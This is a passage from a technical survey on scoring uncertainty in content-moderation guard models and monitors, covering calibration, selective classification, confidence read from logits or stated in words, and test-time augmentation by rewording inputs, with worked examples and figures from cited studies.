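# Test-time augmentation and prediction spread as uncertainty estimates for moderation and monitoring

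## Confidence scores, errors and the choice to involve a person

A content moderation model labels a post, an image or a chatbot prompt, for example as "flag" or "do not flag". A monitor watches a stream of network traffic, log entries or an AI agent's actions and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Both judge every item and make some mistakes. People can correct these mistakes but have time to read only a few items, so a platform needs a score to select them. One candidate is the model's confidence, which can be read from its output probabilities after a single pass. Another is spread, which is how much the predictions for one item differ when someone alters the input, uses another model or runs the same model again. Test-time augmentation is one way to measure spread, by running the model on several altered versions of an input and averaging or comparing the results.

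Human reviewers are getting scarcer at the largest platforms. In June, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that, according to Meta, AI already did half of the company's content review. In November, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relayed employees' accounts of "skeleton teams", some at half their former size, and of AI systems that take down posts they should leave up. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average. Even on Meta's figures, many mistakes remain, and somebody has to find them. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice between trusting the model's verdict and escalating the item to a person, and estimates that this choice comes up billions of times a day.

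So which score best picks out the wrong verdicts?

### Confidence, margin and entropy

A model with two labels computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label, and the softmax function turns the two logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The model flags an item when $p$, the probability of "flag", is above 0.5. Its logit confidence is the probability of the predicted label, $c = \max(p, 1-p)$, which lies between 0.5 and 1.

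Two other scores turn up often. The margin $m$ is the gap between the logits of the top label and the runner-up. Entropy measures how evenly the model divides its probability between the labels:

$$H = -c\log_2 c - (1-c)\log_2(1-c)$$

It equals 1 bit at an even split and 0 when the model puts everything on one label.

With two labels, confidence, margin and entropy rank posts by uncertainty in the same order, so a reviewer with time for fifty posts gets the same fifty whichever score is used. Softmax gives $c = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, so confidence $c$ rises with the margin $m$, and entropy falls as confidence rises from 0.5 to 1. A confidence of 0.6 corresponds to a margin of 0.41 and an entropy of 0.97 bits, while a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a margin of 2.20 and an entropy of 0.47 bits.

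With more than two labels, the scores can rank posts differently. Suppose a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for one post, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for another. Both posts have the same top probability, but the first is more uncertain by margin and the second is more uncertain by entropy. Bachar and colleagues let their models answer "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition", so they had reason to record top probability, margin and entropy separately.

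### Calibration and error ranking

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right: of all the verdicts it gives with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ verdicts into $B$ bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights that difference by the number of verdicts $n_b$ in the bin:

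$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

A model might give 100 verdicts, 60 with a confidence of 0.95 and 40 with a confidence of 0.70. If 54 of the 60 are right, accuracy in that bin is 0.90, which is 0.05 below the stated confidence. If 28 of the 40 are right, accuracy is 0.70 and matches the stated confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin, which is 0.03.

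Error ranking is a separate property: how well a score places wrong verdicts below right ones, whatever its numerical values. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 no better than chance. (Moderation papers also use AUROC for how well a model separates harmful posts from harmless ones, which is a different quantity.)

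Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for ranking predictions. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) gives the simplest case. If every prediction is assigned the model's average accuracy as its confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the scores are identical, so nobody can use them to choose which items to check. Scores can also rank predictions well while being poorly calibrated. Squeezing all the confidences into the range from 0.50 to 0.51 without changing their order preserves the ranking but makes the numbers meaningless as probabilities.

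Recalibration therefore does little for a team that can review only a fixed number of items. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores leaves the model deciding exactly the same items. With two labels, this includes temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number. With more labels, temperature scaling can reorder items a little, so they tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. It improved calibration but left the ranking about as far from ideal as before. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking most. These are image classifiers, so the results are little guide to how much a moderation team would gain, but they do show that a new score has to change the order of the items to help.

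Calibration measures can also mislead when toxic comments are rare. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a toxicity classifier on Wikipedia discussions and ran it on comments from news sites. Its Brier score, the mean squared gap between probability and label, improved from 0.055 on Wikipedia to 0.025 on the news comments. But its AUROC, which measures how well it separates toxic comments from harmless ones, fell from 0.97 to 0.78. Only about 2.5% of the news comments were toxic, against nearly 10% on Wikipedia, and a model can get a good Brier score on such data by confidently calling almost everything harmless.

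Calibration still matters when a team sets its threshold from the costs of a review and an error, because the team is then using the score as a probability.

### Ten items, worked through

Coverage is the share of items left to the model, and selective risk is the error rate on that share. Suppose a model gives verdicts on ten posts and someone sorts the verdicts from most to least confident. The verdicts at ranks 6, 9 and 10 are wrong. People review the list from the bottom up.

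| Posts left to the model | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0% |

The first two reviews each catch an error. The next two slightly raise the error rate among the remaining posts, because they remove correct verdicts and leave the error at rank 6 in place. No ranking could achieve an error rate below 12.5% at 80% coverage, since two reviews can remove at most two of the three errors. A perfect ranking would reach zero at 70% coverage.

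AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong verdict in which the right verdict ranks higher. Seven right verdicts and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The error at rank 6 has five right verdicts above it, and the errors at ranks 9 and 10 have seven each, so the AUROC is 19/21, or 0.90.

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. The discrete form in *ShiftGuard* (2026) is the mean of the error rates among the top one, top two, and so on up to all ten, which here is 0.096. This number means little alone because, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out, AURC mixes the quality of the ranking with the model's overall error rate. That paper therefore compares AURC with two reference values. Random ordering gives an expected risk of 30% at every coverage, so its AURC is 0.30. The best possible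 ordering, with all three errors at the bottom, gives 0.065. The example is 13% of the way from best to random.

If the error at rank 6 moves to rank 1, so that the model's surest verdict is wrong, AUROC drops to 0.67, which is still better than chance. AURC jumps to 0.32, which is worse than shuffling the posts, because the top item belongs to every set of retained verdicts and a mistake there is counted ten times. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes this weight on confident failures as excessive. Whether it is excessive depends on the use. A platform that automates only its surest removals should care a great deal about an error at the very top, whereas one that can review only the bottom 5% would learn more from the selective risk at 95% coverage.

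Kivlichan and colleagues connect the ranking to the accuracy of people and model together. If people review a share $\alpha$ of the items and always decide correctly, then

$$\text{combined accuracy} = \text{model accuracy} + \alpha \times \text{review efficiency}$$

where review efficiency is the share of reviewed items that the model had wrong. In the original ten-post example, reviewing the bottom two gives 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 90%. The formula counts every error as equally worth catching; *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on impact, cost and whether a reviewer can do anything about the error. The assumption of an infallible reviewer is a bigger simplification, because on some posts reviewers disagree with one another.

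### Contested items and unfamiliar ones

Uncertainty about a label can come from the item or from the model. If five trained reviewers split three to two on a sarcastic post about a politician, the post itself is ambiguous, and more training data will not settle its label. But the model may also get a familiar slur wrong because it has never seen the new spelling, even though every reviewer recognises it.

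Uncertainty that comes from the item is called aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from the model is called epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary resolves only the question about the word. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also concede that the distinction is less clear on closer inspection. Extra information about an item can remove doubt that seemed inherent. For example, a sarcastic reply may stop being ambiguous once the reviewer sees the thread above it.

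Writers also use "epistemic" differently. Bachar and colleagues send "tough calls", where the evidence is unclear, to senior reviewers. They class "policy gaps", where the rules do not cover the case, as epistemic and treat them as a reason to update the policy or retrain the model. But human reviewers would disagree about a case the rules do not cover, so in the terms used here much of that uncertainty belongs to the item until someone rewrites the rule.

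A contested verdict therefore differs from a wrong one. A verdict counts as wrong when it differs from the reference label, which may be only a majority vote. Leaving the sarcastic post up counts as an error, although two of the five reviewers would have done the same. Flagging it counts as correct, though the post is just as contested. When the model misses the misspelled slur, its verdict is wrong even though the post is not contested at all.

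Sending the slur to a person corrects a mistake, but sending the sarcastic post to one person adds only one more opinion, and with a 60–40 split that opinion goes against the majority two times in five. Rabanser and Papernot count such items as irreducible noise, because even the best possible classifier errs on them and no score can predict which way an individual label fell. A score that finds contested posts may still do well in tests of error detection, because many errors occur on those posts.

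Kivlichan and colleagues explain why one pass can miss the uncertainty that comes from the model itself. The output probability describes how labels vary given one fixed set of learned parameters. Seeing what the model has failed to learn requires checking how much that probability would change under other parameters that fit the training data about as well. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out that an ordinary classifier's confidence reflects distance from the boundary it has learned between labels. The classifier can't reliably detect that an item resembles nothing in its training data, so an unfamiliar post can land far from the boundary and be misclassified with high confidence.

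Prediction spread is meant to capture uncertainty that a single pass through a model misses. A team can alter the input, for instance by rewording a post, and see whether the verdict changes. It can also give the same item to several models and compare their verdicts, or run one model on the item repeatedly, with some randomness in its answers, and count how often they agree.

### The reject option

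In 1957, C. K. Chow set out a way for a character-recognition classifier to decline to answer, and he returned to the idea in 1970. His rule, which Rabanser (2025) states formally in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, compares the cost of an error with the cost of a rejection. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs $c_r$, the classifier should reject whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds $c_r$. With two labels and $c_r = 0.2$, it should reject whenever $p$, the probability of one of the labels, lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The rule assumes the true probabilities are known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they usually are not in real problems. According to Yildirim, Ozer and Davulcu (2019), in *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener found the costs hard to specify too, and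 studied the trade-off between risk and coverage instead.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applies selective classification, in which a model declines to classify items it is unsure about, to deep networks. Its algorithm uses labelled examples to choose a confidence threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate on the classified items below a target. The confidence score only has to rank the items sensibly. The paper also includes an early comparison of confidence with Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how much the output varies over several passes when random parts of the network are switched off each time. The two scores performed almost identically on two sets of small images. On the much larger ImageNet, when the model classified only the 60% of images with the best scores, the error rate was 10% using confidence and more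 than 20% using dropout.

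## Confidence read from a model's output probabilities

The image classifiers that Geifman and El-Yaniv tested have one logit for each label. Most guard models are language models, which write their verdict as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token they write, they compute a logit for every token in their vocabulary, so getting a confidence from them takes a few extra steps.

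### From two logits to a confidence

The first step is to fix the answer format so that the verdict falls on a single known token. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) ends the prompt with the opening of a data field called "classification", so that the next token should be "Safe" or "Unsafe". *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) uses a multiple-choice question in which (A) means flag and (B) means do not flag. Letters also work when the labels themselves are several tokens long.

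The next step is to read the logits of the two verdict tokens at that position, $z_u$ for "unsafe" and $z_s$ for "safe", and drop all the others. A softmax over the remaining two gives the probability of "unsafe", as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}}$$

The logit confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$.

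Suppose a guard model puts 63% of its probability on "unsafe", 7% on "safe" and 30% on other tokens. Renormalising over the two labels gives 0.63/0.70, a confidence of 0.90. The score leaves out the other 30%, which might have been the start of a refusal or of an answer in another format. This hardly matters when the output format is strict. In the setup of Chegini and colleagues, for example, the two labels together usually take nearly all the probability.

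### Temperature scaling

Guard models tend to be overconfident, and the standard repair is to divide both logits by one number $T$, the temperature. With two labels and a margin $m$, the confidence becomes

$$c_T = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5. To choose $T$, a team finds the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood on a set of labelled items. This is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the model's probability for the correct label.

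For example, two posts with margins of 6 and 12 have raw confidences of 0.998 and 0.999994, which both look like certainty. Dividing the margins by $T = 6$ lowers the confidences to 0.73 and 0.88, which a person can use. But the verdicts do not change, and the second post still ranks above the first, because $m/T$ rises with the margin $m$ for any positive $T$.

Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the order of items only if they all share one temperature. If a platform fits $T = 4$ for English and $T = 2$ for Welsh, an English post with a margin of 4 gets a confidence of 0.73, while a Welsh post with a margin of 3 gets 0.82, even though the English post has the larger raw margin.

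How much temperature scaling helps seems to depend on the labelled items used to fit the temperature. Hu pooled items from seven safety benchmarks, fitted one temperature per model on half of them and tested on the other half. The best temperatures for six general-purpose language models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Liu and colleagues assumed that matching labelled data would often be missing, so they fitted each guard model's temperature on XSTest, a small set that includes harmless prompts with alarming wording, and applied it to everything else. Average ECE fell from 14.4% to 14.0% for WildGuard on prompts but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge on responses. The two studies used different models, so the fitting data may not fully explain the difference in results.

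### How well calibrated guard models are

The starting figures of 14.4% and 11.4% were the best averages Liu and colleagues found in October 2024 when they tested nine open guard models on twelve datasets. Several of the models gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of plainly harmful prompts and 33.8% on the OpenAI Moderation set, so a figure from one kind of traffic does not reliably predict the figure for another.

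Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen guard models on seven datasets in *Safety Reconstructed*. Qwen3Guard 8B, which separated safe from unsafe items best on average, had an average ECE of 13.8%. ECE figures are safest to compare within a single study, so this result doesn't establish that calibration has failed to improve since Liu and colleagues' 2024 study. The two studies report different ECEs even for the same model on the same dataset. For Llama Guard 3 on the OpenAI Moderation set, Liu and colleagues report 13.9% and Lek and colleagues 7.1%.

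LLaDA-Guard, the model that Lek and colleagues built, had the best average in the 2026 comparison, at 8.75%. To get its probability, it hides some of the words in the text under review and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It uses the difference between the two log-likelihoods in place of $z_u - z_s$. Because every hidden word contributes, one alarming phrase should have less influence than it has on a single verdict token. The result is encouraging, but the lead is narrow. Llama Guard 3 averaged 9.5% and was much better calibrated on the OpenAI Moderation set, at 7.1% against 16.0%. LLaDA-Guard also averages over three random choices of hidden words for each label, so its score requires more than one pass.

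ECE is a poor measure of confident errors, which matter most for review. Lek and colleagues therefore also measured the share of all items that a guard model gets wrong with confidence above 90%. LLaDA-Guard scored low on both this rate and ECE, while Qwen3Guard scored substantially higher on both. If a guard model judges 800 of 1,000 posts with confidence above 90% and gets 60 of those wrong, the rate is 6%. A review team that reads only the 200 least confident posts will catch none of those 60 errors.

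Negative log-likelihood exposes such errors because its penalty for a wrong verdict keeps growing with confidence, from 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9 to 6.9 at 0.999. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same ECE in this comparison (12.7% and 12.6%), but their negative log-likelihoods were 1.69 and 0.50, evidently because Llama Guard 4 makes some mistakes with extreme confidence.

Calibration can differ just as sharply between harmful and harmless items. Hu found that Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model that flags almost everything, had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, so its overall ECE of 37% doesn't reflect its calibration on either group.

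### Why reasoning saturates the final token

Some guard models write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict, which often improves accuracy but can make the confidence score useless. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a reasoning guard model with 3 billion parameters that judges text and images, and found that 99.8% of its verdict scores were at zero or one.

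Such scores leave few usable thresholds. Suppose most harmful posts and 3% of harmless posts score 1, and the platform can accept false alarms on only 1% of harmless posts. Flagging every post that scores 1 would exceed that limit, but a threshold that excludes those harmless posts would also miss the harmful posts with the same score. At a 1% false-positive rate, the guard model in Na's test kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches. ResponseGuard, a model Na built to give its verdict in a single pass without reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. The two models also differ in size and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

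Chegini and colleagues come closer to doing so, because they ran the same models with reasoning switched on and off. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier that could work in either mode. At a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe items without reasoning and 13.8% with it. On one set of model responses, the reasoning version caught 97.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 17.9% of the safe ones at its default threshold, but it caught none of the unsafe ones when the threshold was tightened to allow only 1% false positives.

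They then traced how the confidence built up by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the verdict probabilities. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged over all the false alarms, the probability of the wrong verdict rose steadily as the reasoning went on.

The cause lies in what the final token measures. Write $r$ for a chain of reasoning. The model's overall probability of "unsafe" is an average over all the chains it might have written:

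$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{post}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{post})\,P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{post}, r)$$

When a model reasons before giving a verdict, the probability of the verdict token depends on the chain of reasoning that was sampled. If the chain has already concluded that a post is a threat, the verdict token just repeats that conclusion. Suppose 70% of the possible chains end in "unsafe" and 30% in "safe", each followed by the matching verdict token with probability 0.99. The overall probability of "unsafe" is about 0.70, but a single chain shows a confidence of 0.99 in either verdict. Sampling several chains can reveal this uncertainty, but only if the sampled chains end in different verdicts.

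Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, also describe the verdict token as a step that extracts a decision from the reasoning. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 items from the OpenAI Moderation set. One version learned from labelled examples to output the label directly. The other learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

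| Model | Training | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Labelled examples | 16.3% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Labelled examples | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Labelled examples | 11.9% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 11.2% | 10.7% |

The reinforcement-trained models make fewer errors, but their ECE is almost exactly their error rate, as happens when a model gives nearly every verdict a confidence of 1. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then the share of wrong verdicts. The reward doesn't prevent this, because it is the same for a correct verdict at a confidence of 0.55 as at 0.99. Yaldiz and colleagues also drew 64 answers per question from the untrained models to look for well-calibrated chains that training could have reinforced, and concluded that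 there were none. They instead changed the training to adjust the probability of the verdict token directly, which lowered ECE by up to 9 points at about the same accuracy.

Some remedies need no training. Chegini and colleagues told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. On one set of chatbot prompts, this raised the recall of the reasoning model QwQ-32B at a 1% false-positive rate from 21.5% to 40.1%, although running without reasoning still did better overall. Averaging the scores from the two modes worked well for spotting answers that their source documents do not support. On questions about Covid, recall at the same false-positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% for the average. Reasoning helped there because the model made very few false alarms on that set, so how much reasoning hurts recall depends on how many confident false alarms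 a model makes.

### Hidden probabilities, answer formats and confident errors

Many commercial services do not return token probabilities. Hu could read them for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini but not for the reasoning model gpt-5.4-mini. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their study because those services' scores cannot simply be treated as probabilities.

Where the probabilities are available, they depend on the answer format. Hu swapped the letters, so that (A) meant do not flag and (B) meant flag, and repeated the test with four models on three benchmarks. In 4 of the 12 combinations, the swap reversed the model's main type of error. The most extreme case was OLMo-2-7B on a set of moral judgements. Before the swap, it flagged 3% of the acceptable actions and missed 80% of the immoral ones. Afterwards it flagged 73% and missed 2%, so a large part of its "confidence"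 was evidently a preference for one letter.

Contextual calibration can correct such a bias by measuring it on an empty input. It divides each label's probability by the probability that label gets when the post is blank. Unlike temperature scaling, this shifts every item towards one label, so it can change both the verdicts and the order of the confidences. Liu and colleagues found that it lowered average ECE on prompts for five of the six guard models that judge them. The exception, WildGuard, assigns a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200, and its average ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. Classifying a blank prompt as safe is reasonable, so treating that result entirely as bias overcorrects.

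None of these adjustments can find an error if the model was confident for a bad reason, because a probability near 1 looks the same whether it is based on the whole text or on one phrase in the wrong part of it. Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to guard models a little at a time and recomputed the probability of "unsafe" at each step. In several models it jumped from low to near certain as soon as a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even where the rest of the prompt made clear that the card's owner was fictional. In another test, where the task was to judge the response, they kept a safe response fixed and replaced the safe prompt before it with an unsafe one. The share of responses flagged rose by 31 percentage points for WildGuard and 42 points for Qwen3Guard.

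### Confidence stated in words

When a service hides the probabilities, users usually ask the model to state its confidence as a number, for example from 0 to 100. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its output. In the setup of *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model writes its reasoning, then its answer and then its confidence, so everything it has already written influences the number. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) treats such a number as one noisy observation. It also cites earlier work in which stated confidence did better than token probabilities.

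The quality of stated confidence varies widely between models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 commercial models and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives a score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 0.103, but five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all of its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%. The questions covered spatial puzzles, arithmetic, word lookup and facts nobody could know, so the results are weak evidence about moderation.

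On moderation tasks, stated confidence seems better calibrated than logit confidence but worse at ranking errors. Hu found both results in all six general-purpose models tested. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE was 37% with logit confidence and 19% with stated confidence. Stated confidence ranks errors poorly partly because models use few distinct values. Suppose a model states 95 for 5% of harmless posts and for most harmful ones. A team limited to 1% false alarms can't set its threshold at 95, and any higher threshold would miss most harmful posts. Saturated token probabilities create the same kind of ties.

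Chegini and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated confidence in QwQ-32B at a 1% false-positive rate. Without reasoning, the model caught 30.6% of unsafe items using token probabilities and 10.0% using stated confidence. With reasoning, it caught 16.8% and 15.5%, respectively. At least for this model and threshold, a team that has only stated confidence loses very little detection once reasoning has pushed the verdict token's probability close to 0 or 1.

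## Disagreement across altered versions of the same input

Test-time augmentation can help show whether a confident verdict depends on the whole post or on a single phrase. A team alters the input in ways that should leave the right answer unchanged, runs the model on the original and each altered version, and combines the results. The team might mirror a photograph, rotate it slightly or add some noise. Posts are usually reworded.

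### Averaging and measuring disagreement

Suppose there are $K$ versions of an item, the first of which is the original, and the model gives version $k$ a probability $p_k$ of being unsafe. The average is

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k$$

and the variance across versions is

$$v = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - \bar p)^2$$

The share of versions that keep the original verdict is

$$a = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_k = \hat y_1]$$

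where $\hat y_k$ is the verdict on version $k$ and the bracket counts 1 when the two verdicts match.

The average is a new prediction that can replace the original one and may be more accurate. The variance and the share measure how much the prediction changes across the altered versions. A team can measure this disagreement and still act on the original prediction, or use the average without measuring disagreement at all.

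| Item | Probability of "unsafe" in five versions | Average | Standard deviation | Versions that keep the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55, 0.52, 0.58, 0.54, 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 5 of 5 |
| B | 0.95, 0.93, 0.40, 0.96, 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 4 of 5 |

A is the more doubtful item by its average, and B by its variance. A reviewer who used only the variance would skip A, although the model is close to even odds on every version of it. A reviewer who used only the average would see a fairly safe 0.83 for B and miss the version that fell to 0.40. The share of unchanged verdicts has a further weakness, because with five versions it can take only five values and many items therefore tie.

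### What the variance measures

Researchers in medical imaging first used altered images to improve accuracy. For example, they combined predictions for several versions of the same picture of a skin lesion. In 2018 Ayhan and Berens used the same procedure to estimate uncertainty in classifying retinal photographs. Wang, Li and colleagues then gave the procedure a mathematical basis in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* (2018). They treat a scan as one of many that the scanner could have produced of the same anatomy. Because a fetus can lie at any angle, they rotated fetal scans by random angles from the full 360 degrees. They also added random flips, changes of scale and noise.

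Their task was segmentation, which here meant labelling every pixel as brain or background. They ran a network on 20 versions of each slice, turned each output back to the original position and took a majority vote at every pixel. Their uncertainty score was the entropy of the votes. They compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which alters the network instead of the image. In several scans, dropout gave low uncertainty to large areas the network had labelled wrongly, whereas the outputs from the altered images differed there. Voting also improved the segmentation a little. For one network, the overlap with the radiologists' outlines rose from 91.9% to 92.9%, compared with 92.0% for dropout.

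Wang and colleagues call what they measured aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the item, because the variation reflects how the image was taken. Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *VALUES*, argue that disagreement across versions mostly reflects the model. They split the entropy of the average prediction into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{disagreement between versions}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{uncertainty within versions}}$$

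Disagreement accounts for only 0.001 of the 0.993 bits of total uncertainty for item A. For item B, it accounts for 0.20 of 0.66 bits, and the remaining 0.46 is uncertainty within versions.

Kahl and colleagues count the disagreement term as model uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more training data can remove. They reason that training often includes flipped and noisy copies of each image, so a network that has learned its training data perfectly gives the same answer to every version of a training image. If its answers differ across versions of a new image, that image must be unlike the training data, and adding it to the training set would remove the disagreement.

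Their experiments partly support this. They trained a network on street scenes from a computer game and tested how well each score distinguished those scenes from photographs of real streets. The disagreement term had an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.67 for uncertainty within versions and 0.90 for disagreement among five separately trained networks. The two kinds of uncertainty were much less clearly separated on lung scans that four radiologists had outlined. Uncertainty within versions correlated at 0.48 with the places where the radiologists disagreed, as expected, but the disagreement term also correlated with them at 0.38.

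The dispute arises partly because the two groups calculated different things. Wang and colleagues counted votes. A single vote has no entropy, so the second term in Kahl and colleagues' formula is zero and the whole score measures disagreement. By that formula, Wang and colleagues measured model uncertainty but called it data uncertainty.

Kahl and colleagues' argument is the better supported of the two for images, but it assumes that the model was trained on the same alterations. If a guard model never saw reworded posts in training, which is possible, its verdicts could vary even on familiar material, and the variance would be a weaker sign that a post is new to it.

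The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty may not matter much for choosing what to review. When Kahl and colleagues tested how well each score found badly segmented images, total entropy did consistently better than average on images like those in training, since both kinds of uncertainty cause errors. Groups of separately trained networks found failures best, and test-time augmentation was close behind. Augmentation needed only one trained network, run 4 or 16 times per image.

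### Deferring the doubtful pixels

Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, tested whether such scores help decide what to defer to a person, using a network that marks blood vessels in retinal photographs. Maganti ran the network on six versions of each image (the original, two mirror images and three rotations) and measured the variance at each pixel. Deferring the 25% of pixels with the highest variance in each image cut the error rate from 6.4% on all pixels to 1.3% on the rest. Those figures imply that a little over a fifth of the deferred pixels were wrong, so a person would mostly have been reviewing correct ones.

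The variance ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for 30 passes of Monte Carlo dropout. That gap is uncertain because another comparison in the same paper reports an AUROC of 0.84 for dropout with the same number of passes, and because the test set had only 20 images.

A more serious problem is that the main comparison has no score based on single-pass confidence. It lists the ordinary network with an AUROC of 0.5, as if its output probabilities held no information about its errors. Most errors fell on thin vessels and the edges of vessels, where those probabilities may well have been close to 0.5. The study therefore shows that variance can be used to detect errors, but not whether six passes detect more errors than a single pass.

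Maganti also combined the two signals. In the notation used so far, with $c$ as the larger of $\bar p$ and $1-\bar p$, the combined score is

$$s = 2v(1-c)$$

The combined score is highest for pixels where the versions disagree and their average prediction is close to even odds. With a fixed threshold, reducing the error rate to 2.9% required deferring 13.2% of pixels using variance alone and 12.1% using the combined score. The combined score's gain over variance alone was larger for dropout.

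Multiplication still gives item A a small product because its variance is so small, and item B scores 44 times as high. Neither signal can reveal an error that the network makes confidently in every version. Maganti's example is thin vessels that the network confidently labels as background, which Maganti calls the most important failure to explain to clinicians.

### From flips to rewordings

Software can rotate an image exactly and undo the rotation. Sentences have no comparable operation, so researchers usually ask a language model to reword the text. SPUQ (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early method of this kind, varies both the wording of a prompt and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. It then computes an uncertainty score from the variation in the answers.

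Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, asked Qwen3-8B to rephrase each question "in your own words (preserving its meaning)". They used a high temperature to vary the wording, discarded copies and duplicates, and kept six versions per question. They used a stricter procedure for the reworded questions that stood in for new user inputs. Each rewording had to differ from the original and end with a question mark. If it failed, the model tried again with a limit of 20 words, and if that also failed, fixed rules made a small edit, such as changing "Which of the following" to "Which option". These filters check form, so they would pass a well-formed question that asked something else, although the paper assesses the quality of the rewordings separately.

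*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used nine rewordings from ChatGPT and also introduced a method that makes larger changes. This second method replaces a keyword with a synonym, a broader term or a narrower term, or deletes it. It then cuts up the resulting sentences, recombines the pieces and repeats the process, with a limit on how far the text may move from the original.

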